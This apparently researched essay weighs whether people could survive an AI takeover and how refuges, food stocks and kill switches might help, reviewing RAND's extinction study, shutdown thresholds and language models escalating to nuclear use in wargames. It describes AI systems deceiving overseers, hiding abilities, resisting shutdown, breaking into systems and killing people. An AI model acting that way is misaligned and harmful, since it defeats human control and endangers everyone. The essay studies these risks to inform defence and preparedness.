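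Like Greenblatt, Christiano thought even a faint motive could be enough for an AI to spare people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on helping strangers, preserving the environment and honouring gods that most people don't believe in. He thought an AI might easily care a little about the civilisation that created it, but accepted that it might also slightly prefer that people die.

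Yudkowsky agrees that sparing people would take few resources. He calculates that the bodies of all eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But he disputes that the AI would want to spare them, and he argues that the size of the solar system has no bearing on that. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but it might then replace people with an improved imitation, which he would count as killing everyone.

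No experiment can settle this yet, since there is no superintelligence to observe. Christiano's argument has the advantage of requiring only a faint motive to spare people, which could come from any of several sources. Soares has a good answer to part of it, which is that the motive would have to concern living people in particular, and many similar motives would not.

An AI might also keep people alive for what they could offer. The usual economic argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes both parties continue to exist. An AI could instead take the land and sunlight that people use and produce more with them itself. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and many were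 slaughtered. This seems a strong argument against the hope that an AI would keep people alive for their ordinary labour.

This argument is weaker against the idea that an AI would keep a few people to study, because the originals might be hard to replace. Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would store copies of human brains and sell them to aliens, which wouldn't require keeping anyone alive.

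Christiano's critics and supporters also disputed whether survivors would be worth killing as potential rivals. One participant calculated that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human for much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the AI could prevent survivors from building a competitor by keeping them under permanent guard instead of killing them.

Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research notes that an AI's slight regard for humans may not be enough to save them if the AI is extremely impatient, or if several AIs are racing to expand and none can slow down without falling behind. Christiano thought such a conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, since getting ahead by a few days could win one AI a much larger share of everything. Soares doubted there would be long fights over resources, because he expected a single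 AI to gain a decisive lead.

Greenblatt also notes that an AI with only a weak preference for keeping people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter of its own. A human-built refuge would then matter only during the takeover, when killing people might be useful enough to the AI to outweigh that preference. People who stayed hidden until the takeover was over might then be kept alive. A refuge could help in this way, but only if the AI was willing to kill people while taking control and still spared the survivors afterwards.

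Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have ruled out every such outcome. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which accompanies their book, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down, and that possibility is no reason to drink the poison.

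### Whether the attempt would succeed

The replies so far concern cases where the AI wins, but a less capable system might kill a great many people and then fail. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, observes that an AI that killed all humans before it could run its entire supply chain would risk destroying itself. Computer chips depend on mines, chemical plants, power stations and highly specialised factories, which people currently operate.

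A superintelligence would presumably know this and wait until robots could do the work. Its need for human workers therefore protects people from a capable AI only for a time. That need offers more hope against a system that is reckless, mistaken about its own abilities or under pressure to act before its developers replace it. AISafety.info accepts that people could survive if something stopped an AI partway through its takeover.

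Greenblatt thinks an AI with a less secure advantage would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would have fewer other ways to win. Failed takeover attempts could also be very deadly, for example if one of several rogue AIs released a pandemic. Masks, food and refuges could help a lot in such cases, because the attacker might eventually be gone.

The replies deny different steps, and most of them don't promise survivors any say over what happens next:

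| Reply | What it denies | Would survivors control their future? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote people are too hard to kill | That the AI would reach everyone | Only if the AI later failed |
| Survivors pose no threat, or guards could contain them | That the AI would have a reason to pursue them | No |
| The AI would keep people for trade or study | That people would be worth less than the resources they use | Probably not |
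| The AI would care about people slightly | That it would let its industry kill them | No |
| The AI would fail partway | That it would gain uncontested control | Possibly |

Any of the five would be good news to someone who wants above all to keep people alive, but most of them offer little to someone who shares Parfit's concern with what humanity might still achieve.

### Resilience among the survival stories

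*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI. In alignment, powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

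Refuges and food stores don't appear among the four stories. The closest are two scenarios that the paper classes under alignment. In "subjugation", AI controls the Earth and leaves people to live in something like a wildlife reserve. In "escape", people flee to Mars or live on spaceships. Both belong under alignment because they work only if the AI doesn't want to kill the people who remain. Even then, they may not count as survival by the paper's standard, which treats a loss of autonomy, or a population drastically reduced for thousands of years, as a failure to survive even if some people live. By that standard, a refuge for a few hundred people succeeds only if their descendants recover both their numbers and their freedom.

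Resilience could still support one of the four stories. Cappelen and colleagues think that a ban might follow a terrible accident, and that if an AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely agree to one. The survivors would be more likely to be able to organise and enforce a ban if they had food, power and working governments, so preparing for the aftermath might help to prevent a second and worse catastrophe.

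The paper calculates the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and it allows for other survival stories. Its "moderate optimist" gives each of four layers a 50% chance of working, for a risk of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Its "pessimist" gives each layer 10%, for a risk of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Adding resilience as a fifth layer with a 10% chance of working would lower the optimist's risk by 0.6 percentage points and the pessimist's by 6.6.

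Back-ups are therefore worth most to people who have little faith in anything else, provided that they have some chance of working. If the risk is 90%, as MIRI's leaders believe, even a back-up with a 1% chance of success would reduce it by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the optimist gains from one that works 10% of the time. Dismissing resilience altogether requires showing that its chance of success is so small that the same money would do more for a ban, not just that a refuge would probably fail. The arguments from pursuit and side effects together make a good case for that if the AI is a superintelligence with uncontested control and no regard for people. They are much weaker if the AI attacks too early and loses.

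## The case that AI would have to kill by means people can withstand

To kill people, even a superintelligence would have to infect, burn, starve or overheat them, or persuade others to do so, and people have long experience of surviving most of these things. A mask filters out a pathogen in the same way whether a terrorist, a careless laboratory or an AI released it. On this view, planners can defend people against AI by defending them against these means of killing, without knowing the AI's goals or how capable it would become.

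It is hard to deny that an AI would need physical means, but some physical means could leave no survivors. No bunker would outlast the overheated Earth that MIRI describes, for example. The argument therefore also requires that the means within an AI's reach would leave some people alive. In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, set out to check whether they would.

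### What RAND tested

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society. They also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

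The team took nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call existential dangers, and worked out what an AI would have to do to cause extinction with each. They doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction help policymakers. Such estimates have become more prominent since, but the following two would not help a planner choose between masks and food. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, though he thinks anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

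RAND's team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government might build AI into its chain of decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI might take control of the weapons without authority. But even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, there would be too few to target everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Billions of people might still die, many from hunger, so emergency food could save many lives even if RAND is right.

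A *Lancet* study of October 2026 named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century but rated both as unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

RAND's team was less confident about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, which the team thought was far more than the species would need to recover. But Vermeer wrote that an engineered disease could probably be deadlier than that, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. An AI would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off and kill them in some other way. The team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. This part of RAND's analysis favours refuges most, because the attacker would have to find every self-sufficient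 group that isolated itself in time.

The third danger came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought people could adapt to ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though the team found it unclear what AI would add. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a very large scale while hiding its purpose, the production itself and the effects on the climate.

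People could not withstand this third means for long, so they would have to find the factories and shut them down. RAND's findings therefore support the weaker claim that people can survive some of the means but have to prevent others.

### Four things an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of killing everyone;
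- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating once the people who maintain it are gone.

The last requirement reflects AI's dependence on human workers, which AI Impacts also pointed out. It matters because, to cause extinction, AI would have to keep killing survivors after the initial catastrophe. If a pandemic shut down the infrastructure that AI relies on, as predicted in the report, hundreds of thousands of people might still be alive.

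All four can serve as warning signs. Inspectors could look for chemical plants that run without human supervision, or for data centres that robots can repair. The objective would be much harder to spot, especially in an AI that was good at deception.

Vermeer accepted that someone might create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally, but argued against halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He instead recommended fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. These are measures for prevention and response, not refuges or food stores. The argument for back-ups extends RAND's reasoning to the third layer.

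RAND's claim about intention is also limited to its three scenarios, in which it says extinction would not be plausible unless someone was deliberately seeking it. MIRI's argument from side effects falls outside those scenarios and doesn't require any wish to kill. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that badly specified objectives or unsafe deployment can cause catastrophic harm without any hostility.

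### Whether control makes the means irrelevant

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that raises awareness of such dangers, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods, and that by choosing them in advance, RAND was trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than its own researchers.

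Its main objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory calculates that killing roughly 0.01% of the population was enough to cause a loss of control. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

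The Dutch example somewhat understates what conquest requires. The figure omits those who died in the four days of fighting before the surrender, and Germany had an army on the ground to occupy the country. An AI would need soldiers, police or robots to do the same. But the example does show a weakness in the case for physical defences, because masks and food stores don't prevent a government from surrendering. If it surrendered before many people had died, these supplies might never be used.

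Control would also weaken the most reassuring of RAND's four requirements, that the AI be able to keep operating without people. An AI that governed its maintainers could keep them at work until robots were ready to replace them. It could then dismantle refuges, confiscate food and forbid people to isolate themselves. RAND's estimate of how many people would survive a sudden attack is a poor guide to how many would survive a century under such control.

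The Observatory also faulted RAND for asking whether each method could kill everyone by itself. RAND's report partly concedes this point, saying that a capable attacker might well combine methods and that a society already in collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one.

The effect of combining several methods of killing depends on who survives the first. If a pandemic left 800,000 people alive and a second catastrophe killed 99% of them at random, 8,000 would remain, and a third like it would leave 80. But many survivors of a pandemic would be alive because they lived on remote islands or had sealed themselves off, and the same isolation might also protect them from the next catastrophe. Combined methods are most dangerous when the attacker chooses the second to reach the people the first missed.

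Readers disagreed about whether the Observatory's reply had answered RAND at all. One commenter argued that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and that the natural way to refute RAND was to give an example of a strategy that would work. Another reader also wanted an example. The first commenter thought the Observatory had moved the goalposts, because losing control of AI doesn't make nuclear weapons any more able to kill everyone. RAND had deliberately considered only methods of extinction and was not offering comfort about the horrors of a nuclear war.

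A reply in defence of the Observatory argued that whoever controls a population can turn part of it against the rest, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI in lasting control would have billions of years to act. This is a good answer to the claim that control changes nothing. The commenter is still right about what RAND tested, which was whether an AI could kill everyone by particular methods. RAND's finding that nuclear weapons probably could not do so stands even if a conqueror could later find another way, but it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking an essential step makes one pathway less likely, but that the total risk depends on the alternatives and on weaknesses that several pathways share.

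### What has changed since RAND's study

RAND's reassurance rested partly on what AI and robots could not yet do. Access to physical systems is the requirement that has weakened most clearly. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face's systems, and AI models have solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. Breaking into a computer network is not the same as running a chemical plant, but the assumption that AI would need people to give it access is out of date.

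The assumption that AI acts only on instructions is also less plausible now. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could cause doomsday. It also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The safety report came out before the Hugging Face break-in, although the goal of the agents in that break-in was nothing like extinction.

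AI has become a more plausible tool for people planning biological attacks. RAND's extinction study placed AI-assisted attacks in the future, but later in 2025 two other RAND researchers concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) that existing models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Neither their conclusion nor the AI Security Institute's more recent, mixed findings show that an AI could carry out an attack alone.

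Robots are the most disputed case. The Observatory thought that the generally capable robots in RAND's disease scenario might not be far off, and a commenter who otherwise defended RAND agreed that it had overestimated how much further robots needed to develop. The Observatory also said RAND had overlooked that people could be hired instead. But in the passages quoted in The Sociable, either human help or capable robots could be used when a pathogen is first released. Robots become essential later, when the human helpers are dead or in hiding.

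Within four months, two of the study's three researchers had revised the outlook. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) considered it plausible that someone could build a generally capable robot "in the near future". They warned that a single software update might put millions of robots under an attacker's control. Their suggested defences again target the means of attack. Manufacturers could give each robot only the features its job requires, so that a hijacked vacuum cleaner could do little harm. Regulators could require robots to take updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and to shut down safely on command.

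Robots could make an AI less dependent on people, and the paper adds that they could also weaken recovery. If robots took over the repair of infrastructure and an attack then made them unusable, there might be too few trained people left to do the work.

None of this shows that machines can already operate without people. To meet RAND's last requirement, they would have to run their whole supply chain and repair one another. A humanoid robot that can do household chores is far from being able to do that. The requirement still offers some protection in late 2026, but it is a poor basis for plans meant to last decades.

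### Trigger, tool or opponent

RAND's later exercises suggest why it can help to defend against the means of attack without knowing who is behind it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so widely. They wanted better analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan before a crisis began. Resilient infrastructure, such as a water system that people can operate by hand, keeps working whoever is behind the attack.

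*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise, which led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's Brian Jackson has since argued more broadly, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. These are judgements by specialists and exercise participants, and they don't measure how well any defence would work.

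The value of a back-up depends on whether the AI triggers a catastrophe by accident or chooses one to kill everyone. In an invented example, the chance of extinction is 10% in a nuclear winter, 20% in a pandemic and 30% in a third kind of global catastrophe, against which food and masks do nothing. If AI triggers one of the three by accident, and each is equally likely, the average chance of extinction is 20%. Food and masks that halve the first two figures reduce the average to 15%. But an AI that is trying to kill everyone, and can choose freely, will pick the third kind, where the chance of extinction is 30% with or without food and masks.

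Planners facing an accident should therefore prepare for the most likely catastrophes, while planners facing an intelligent opponent have to find their own weakest point. Once they strengthen it, the opponent can target the next weakest. But its choice may be limited, because the deadliest method may also be the slowest or the easiest to detect. Closing off the easier methods could then force the opponent to take longer and give people more chances to stop it.

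Emergency food and respirators are most useful when AI triggers another kind of catastrophe, such as a nuclear war started by a faulty warning. They should also help when people use AI as a weapon, although an attacker could ask it how to defeat a particular respirator. Refuges could help in both cases, and the people in them might also outlast a hostile AI that attacked before it could maintain itself. Against an AI that can observe each defence, change its methods and keep running without people, all three measures would at best delay extinction, which would matter only if someone could use the extra time to shut the AI down.

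## The case that back-ups make it affordable to shut AI down

Shutting down an AI that had spread through the world's computers could mean cutting off networks, data centres or even electricity. People would die for lack of food, water and medical care, and a government that expected millions of such deaths might hesitate until it was too late. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University argues that stocks of food and medicine and independent power supplies would make a shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more likely to order one when they needed to. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, food stores would strengthen the response to a catastrophe as well as helping people survive it.

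### What leaders would have to switch off

Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much infrastructure people would lose:

- Class 0 measures affect one site at most, as when a developer stops its own system.
- Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres, disconnect networks or disable robots. If digital systems were down for days, supply chains could fail.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and production over wide areas. They would probably affect billions of people, so he would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control for good.

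If systems got out of hand by accident, for example by interacting too fast for people to follow, he would rely on automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against an AI working to undermine human control, officials would have to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they were confident the threat was gone, because lifting it early could undo their progress. A shutdown might therefore last much longer than the attack that prompted it, and the size of the stocks would limit how long people could endure it.

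Gruetzemacher accepts that back-ups make leaders more willing to act, but only in the second case, because a circuit breaker needs nobody's permission. But someone has to install the circuit breaker and decide when it should trip, and that person would also worry about the harm it could do.

### Two kinds of resilience

One kind of resilience would let people regain control of AI, however capable it becomes. Gruetzemacher suggests that people should always be able to shut down large power systems by hand, and that robots should stop working unless a site under human control regularly renews their permission. He builds on work at RAND suggesting that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits could hold even against a superintelligence. A forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, notes that such safeguards would also protect against a rogue state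 or a company that used AI to seize power. But building them would be a huge undertaking, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could manage it.

The other kind helps people survive the effects of their own emergency measures. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicine and power, and thinks food is the easiest to start with because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Those methods might not work with industry stopped, however. Small Wars Journal (2026) proposes similar preparations for large cyberattacks, including local stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties when their computer systems are impaired. These preparations would also be useful in many emergencies unrelated to AI.

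Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable", unlike a pause in AI development. But he also reports that no state has acted on the research into emergency food, which suggests that resilience is easier to support in principle than to fund.

Back-up power can also make it harder to shut AI down. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, on-site back-up power kept data centres running on two recent occasions when they lost their grid connection. Cutting the power to stop an AI is less likely to work if data centres have their own generators, even though generators in hospitals would make the cut less deadly. Planners would therefore have to choose whose power supply to protect.

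### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher proposes that the threshold for using a measure should be roughly the damage the measure itself would cause. Taken literally, this could mean waiting until the AI had already done that much damage. It makes more sense to compare the harm a shutdown would cause with the harm it could still be expected to prevent, because nothing can undo harm that has already happened.

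Suppose an alarm suggests that an AI is out of control. Let *D* be the number of people it would kill if nobody stopped it, *s* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, and *h* the number of people the shutdown would kill. The shutdown is worth ordering if the probability that the threat is real is greater than

*h* / (*s* × *D*).

In an invented example, an AI would kill 100 million people unless it was shut down. A long shutdown would kill 20 million people in an unprepared country and 2 million in one with good stocks. The table shows how sure the government would need to be that the threat was real to justify a shutdown.

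| Chance that the shutdown works | Threshold without stocks | Threshold with stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 40% | 4% |
| 10% | Never worth it | 20% |

If the threat is 10% likely to be real and the shutdown is certain to work, doing nothing would kill 10 million people on average. The unprepared government should hold back, because a shutdown would kill 20 million, while the prepared one should act. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, but doubts that officials could reach it quickly. A prepared government could justify a shutdown on weaker evidence, and so order one sooner.

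The threshold is lower if the AI might kill everyone. With eight billion lives at stake and a shutdown that is certain to work, it is 0.25% without stocks and 0.025% with them. It would be lower still for someone who, like Parfit, also gives great weight to future generations. For them, almost any credible warning would justify a shutdown whether or not the country had prepared, and stocks would matter mainly because real leaders might not reason that way.

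More precise shutdowns would also lower *h*. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that cutting power to a whole data centre can do more collateral damage than disconnecting one chip. If officials could find and isolate the right machines, most people would keep their electricity and need no emergency food. But even a narrow shutdown could become more harmful as people rely more on AI. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need plans for it. For example, a hospital whose staff had forgotten how to schedule operations without AI would need practice more than supplies.

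### Whether leaders would be readier to act

The best available evidence on how officials might react comes from RAND's exercises on a rogue-AI cyberattack. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues report that every group wanted to shut down systems that might be infected but doubted the government could do so on a large scale. Participants didn't know how their emergency measures would affect society, and they wanted shutdown plans that avoided catastrophic effects on US residents.

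The RAND exercise fits Gruetzemacher's account of why leaders would hesitate, but it doesn't show that stockpiles would change their minds. Participants asked for back-up systems for finance, food and health care, but mainly because they expected the attack to disable the existing ones. RAND did not compare a well-prepared country with an unprepared one. The team is considering future runs that include investments in protecting infrastructure, which would be a better test. Uncertainty also doesn't always lead to hesitation, since fear of further attacks made participants favour more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

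The UK government rejected a shutdown power for a different reason. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal, which the campaign group developed with the MP Alex Sobel, to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The Cabinet Office replied in September 2026 that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model at home would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a doubt about *s* in the formula, and storing more food would not resolve it.

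American officials would also face legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough. If companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Current proposals focus on who should order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that even who should decide, and when a shutdown would be justified, remain open questions.

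Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. They expect that governments might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. But cutting power to a few known buildings would not cause anyone to starve, so food stocks matter most for the widest shutdowns, which are also the hardest to carry out. RAND's Michael Vermeer studied a global internet shutdown in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher notes that Vermeer considered a complete shutdown particularly difficult, and adds that a partial one could still disrupt an AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading.

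### Whether preparedness would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher also argues that preparedness could discourage an AI from trying to take control. An AI might doubt that a government would cut the power if doing so would starve its own people. Stockpiles would make the threat of a shutdown more credible, and stronger infrastructure would make a takeover harder to plan.

This assumes that the AI knows about the preparations, believes that people would use them and weighs its chances before acting. It must also have something to gain by waiting. Suppose preparations reduce an AI's chance of taking control from 30% to 10%, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it has a 20% chance of getting what it wants by cooperating, the preparations deter it. If its developers are about to replace it and cooperation offers only a 5% chance, it will try to take control with or without the preparations. Gruetzemacher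 acknowledges that systems which expect to be replaced soon may take significant risks.

An AI that expects to become more capable might postpone its attempt. The delay would help if people used it to improve their safeguards, but the AI might improve faster. Deterrence also depends on people leaving a well-behaved AI alone. If they often shut systems down after false alarms, an AI has less to gain from good behaviour. And deterrence can't prevent accidents, because they aren't planned.

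The claim is plausible for an AI that makes long-term plans and has good prospects if it cooperates. Nobody has tested whether food stocks would influence such a system, and relying on them to do so would be risky.

### What the argument needs

People would first have to notice the problem in time. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification, but he says that without major new regulation, developers are probably the only ones who could stop a hostile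 AI before wider restrictions on infrastructure become necessary. If a developer stopped it that early, nobody else would need emergency supplies.

Countries would also have to act together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks one country's off switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and across the whole infrastructure, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). Gruetzemacher likewise thinks no country could manage a widely distributed AI alone unless it was prepared to violate other countries' sovereignty. The participants in RAND's exercises wanted a private channel to China for this reason. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, another forum post, suggests that the US and China could each hold a switch for the other's leading laboratories.

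Governments are still far from such an arrangement. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Agreement on that principle would not settle which systems to shut down or who would do it. Stocks in rich countries also would not protect everyone from a worldwide shutdown. They might make those countries' leaders more willing to order one that mainly harmed people elsewhere.

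Most importantly, the AI must still depend on infrastructure that people can reach. If it has its own power and factories beyond human control, *s* is zero, and a shutdown would kill people without stopping the AI. The stocks would only reduce the number of deaths. If a superintelligence hid its abilities, as MIRI expects, people might get no warning until it no longer needed infrastructure they could reach. Gruetzemacher hopes that the first kind of resilience would prevent an AI from becoming this independent. He offers no plan for regaining control if that fails.

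### Mistaken shutdowns

If people can live without networks for a while, a shutdown ordered on a false alarm would kill fewer of them, but leaders may also be quicker to order one. Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much damage. Human decision-makers can also act on a false alarm, and they would have more chances to make that mistake if they were readier to order a shutdown.

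Suppose the government in the earlier example receives ten alarms over several decades and believes that each is 5% likely to be real. Without stocks, it ignores them all, because its threshold for a shutdown is 20%. With stocks, it orders ten shutdowns, which together kill 20 million people. If its estimate is correct and every shutdown works, it prevents 50 million deaths on average, even though nine or ten of the alarms are probably false. But if each alarm is really only 1% likely to be real, the shutdowns prevent just 10 million deaths on average. Preparing would then have doubled the expected death toll, because the government used its stocks to act on alarms it should have ignored.

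## How AI could help start a nuclear war

Emergency food would help people survive a nuclear war whatever its cause, so it is a defence against AI only to the extent that AI makes such a war more likely. AI could do this by producing false warnings or bad advice, by leaving leaders less time to think, or by exposing the weapons a country relies on to retaliate. It could also give a state a reason to attack before a rival gains a decisive lead, or change military technology faster than governments can adjust.

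### Who gives the order

AI could help start a nuclear war without launching a missile itself, and most nuclear powers have ruled out letting it do so. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article adds that section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop.

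Other countries can't easily check such promises, because states keep their command systems secret. The Soviet Union also set a precedent for automation by building Perimetr, a semi-automated system. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Austin Long of MIT, who describes Perimetr in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), thinks an AI version might tempt a leader who wanted to guarantee retaliation but would not name a successor or delegate to commanders.

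The AI Frontiers article argues that war will remain a human political choice because political leaders rarely doubt their own judgement and authoritarian leaders are the least willing to give up control. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. These are good reasons to expect that any launch order will come from a person, but AI could still shape what that person believes when giving it.

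### False warnings

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov ignored a false alarm from his country's early-warning satellites that might otherwise have led to a nuclear war. An AI error could start a war in this way only if it looked like an attack, the people checking the warning believed it, and their leaders launched before anyone discovered the mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) explains why the checks might fail. People under time pressure tend to defer to a machine that seems more capable than they are, and they can't easily question a warning if nobody can trace how the system produced it. A rival might also mistake a malfunction for a deliberate move. But people who have seen a system make mistakes sometimes distrust it too much and could dismiss a warning of a real attack.

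Long considers the added danger modest. American early warning is already highly automated, so the risk from AI should be compared with that of false alarms in the present system. AI could also improve warnings by combining sensor readings with records of earlier launches. The historical evidence comes from older technology and shows that serious errors happen and that people have caught them in time.

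### Advice from language models

There is more evidence on advice, because researchers can put language models into invented crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes in the area of fighting. In 76%, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

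GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The two sets of games also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline alone caused the difference.

Jensen and colleagues got a very different result when they asked models single questions. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, in many versions, and asked each model to recommend one of five actions. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

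Part of the gap arises because one study counted games and the other counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Payne's set-up probably accounts for much of the rest. Some prompts included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again, and one side in the game had a leader with a high tolerance for risk.

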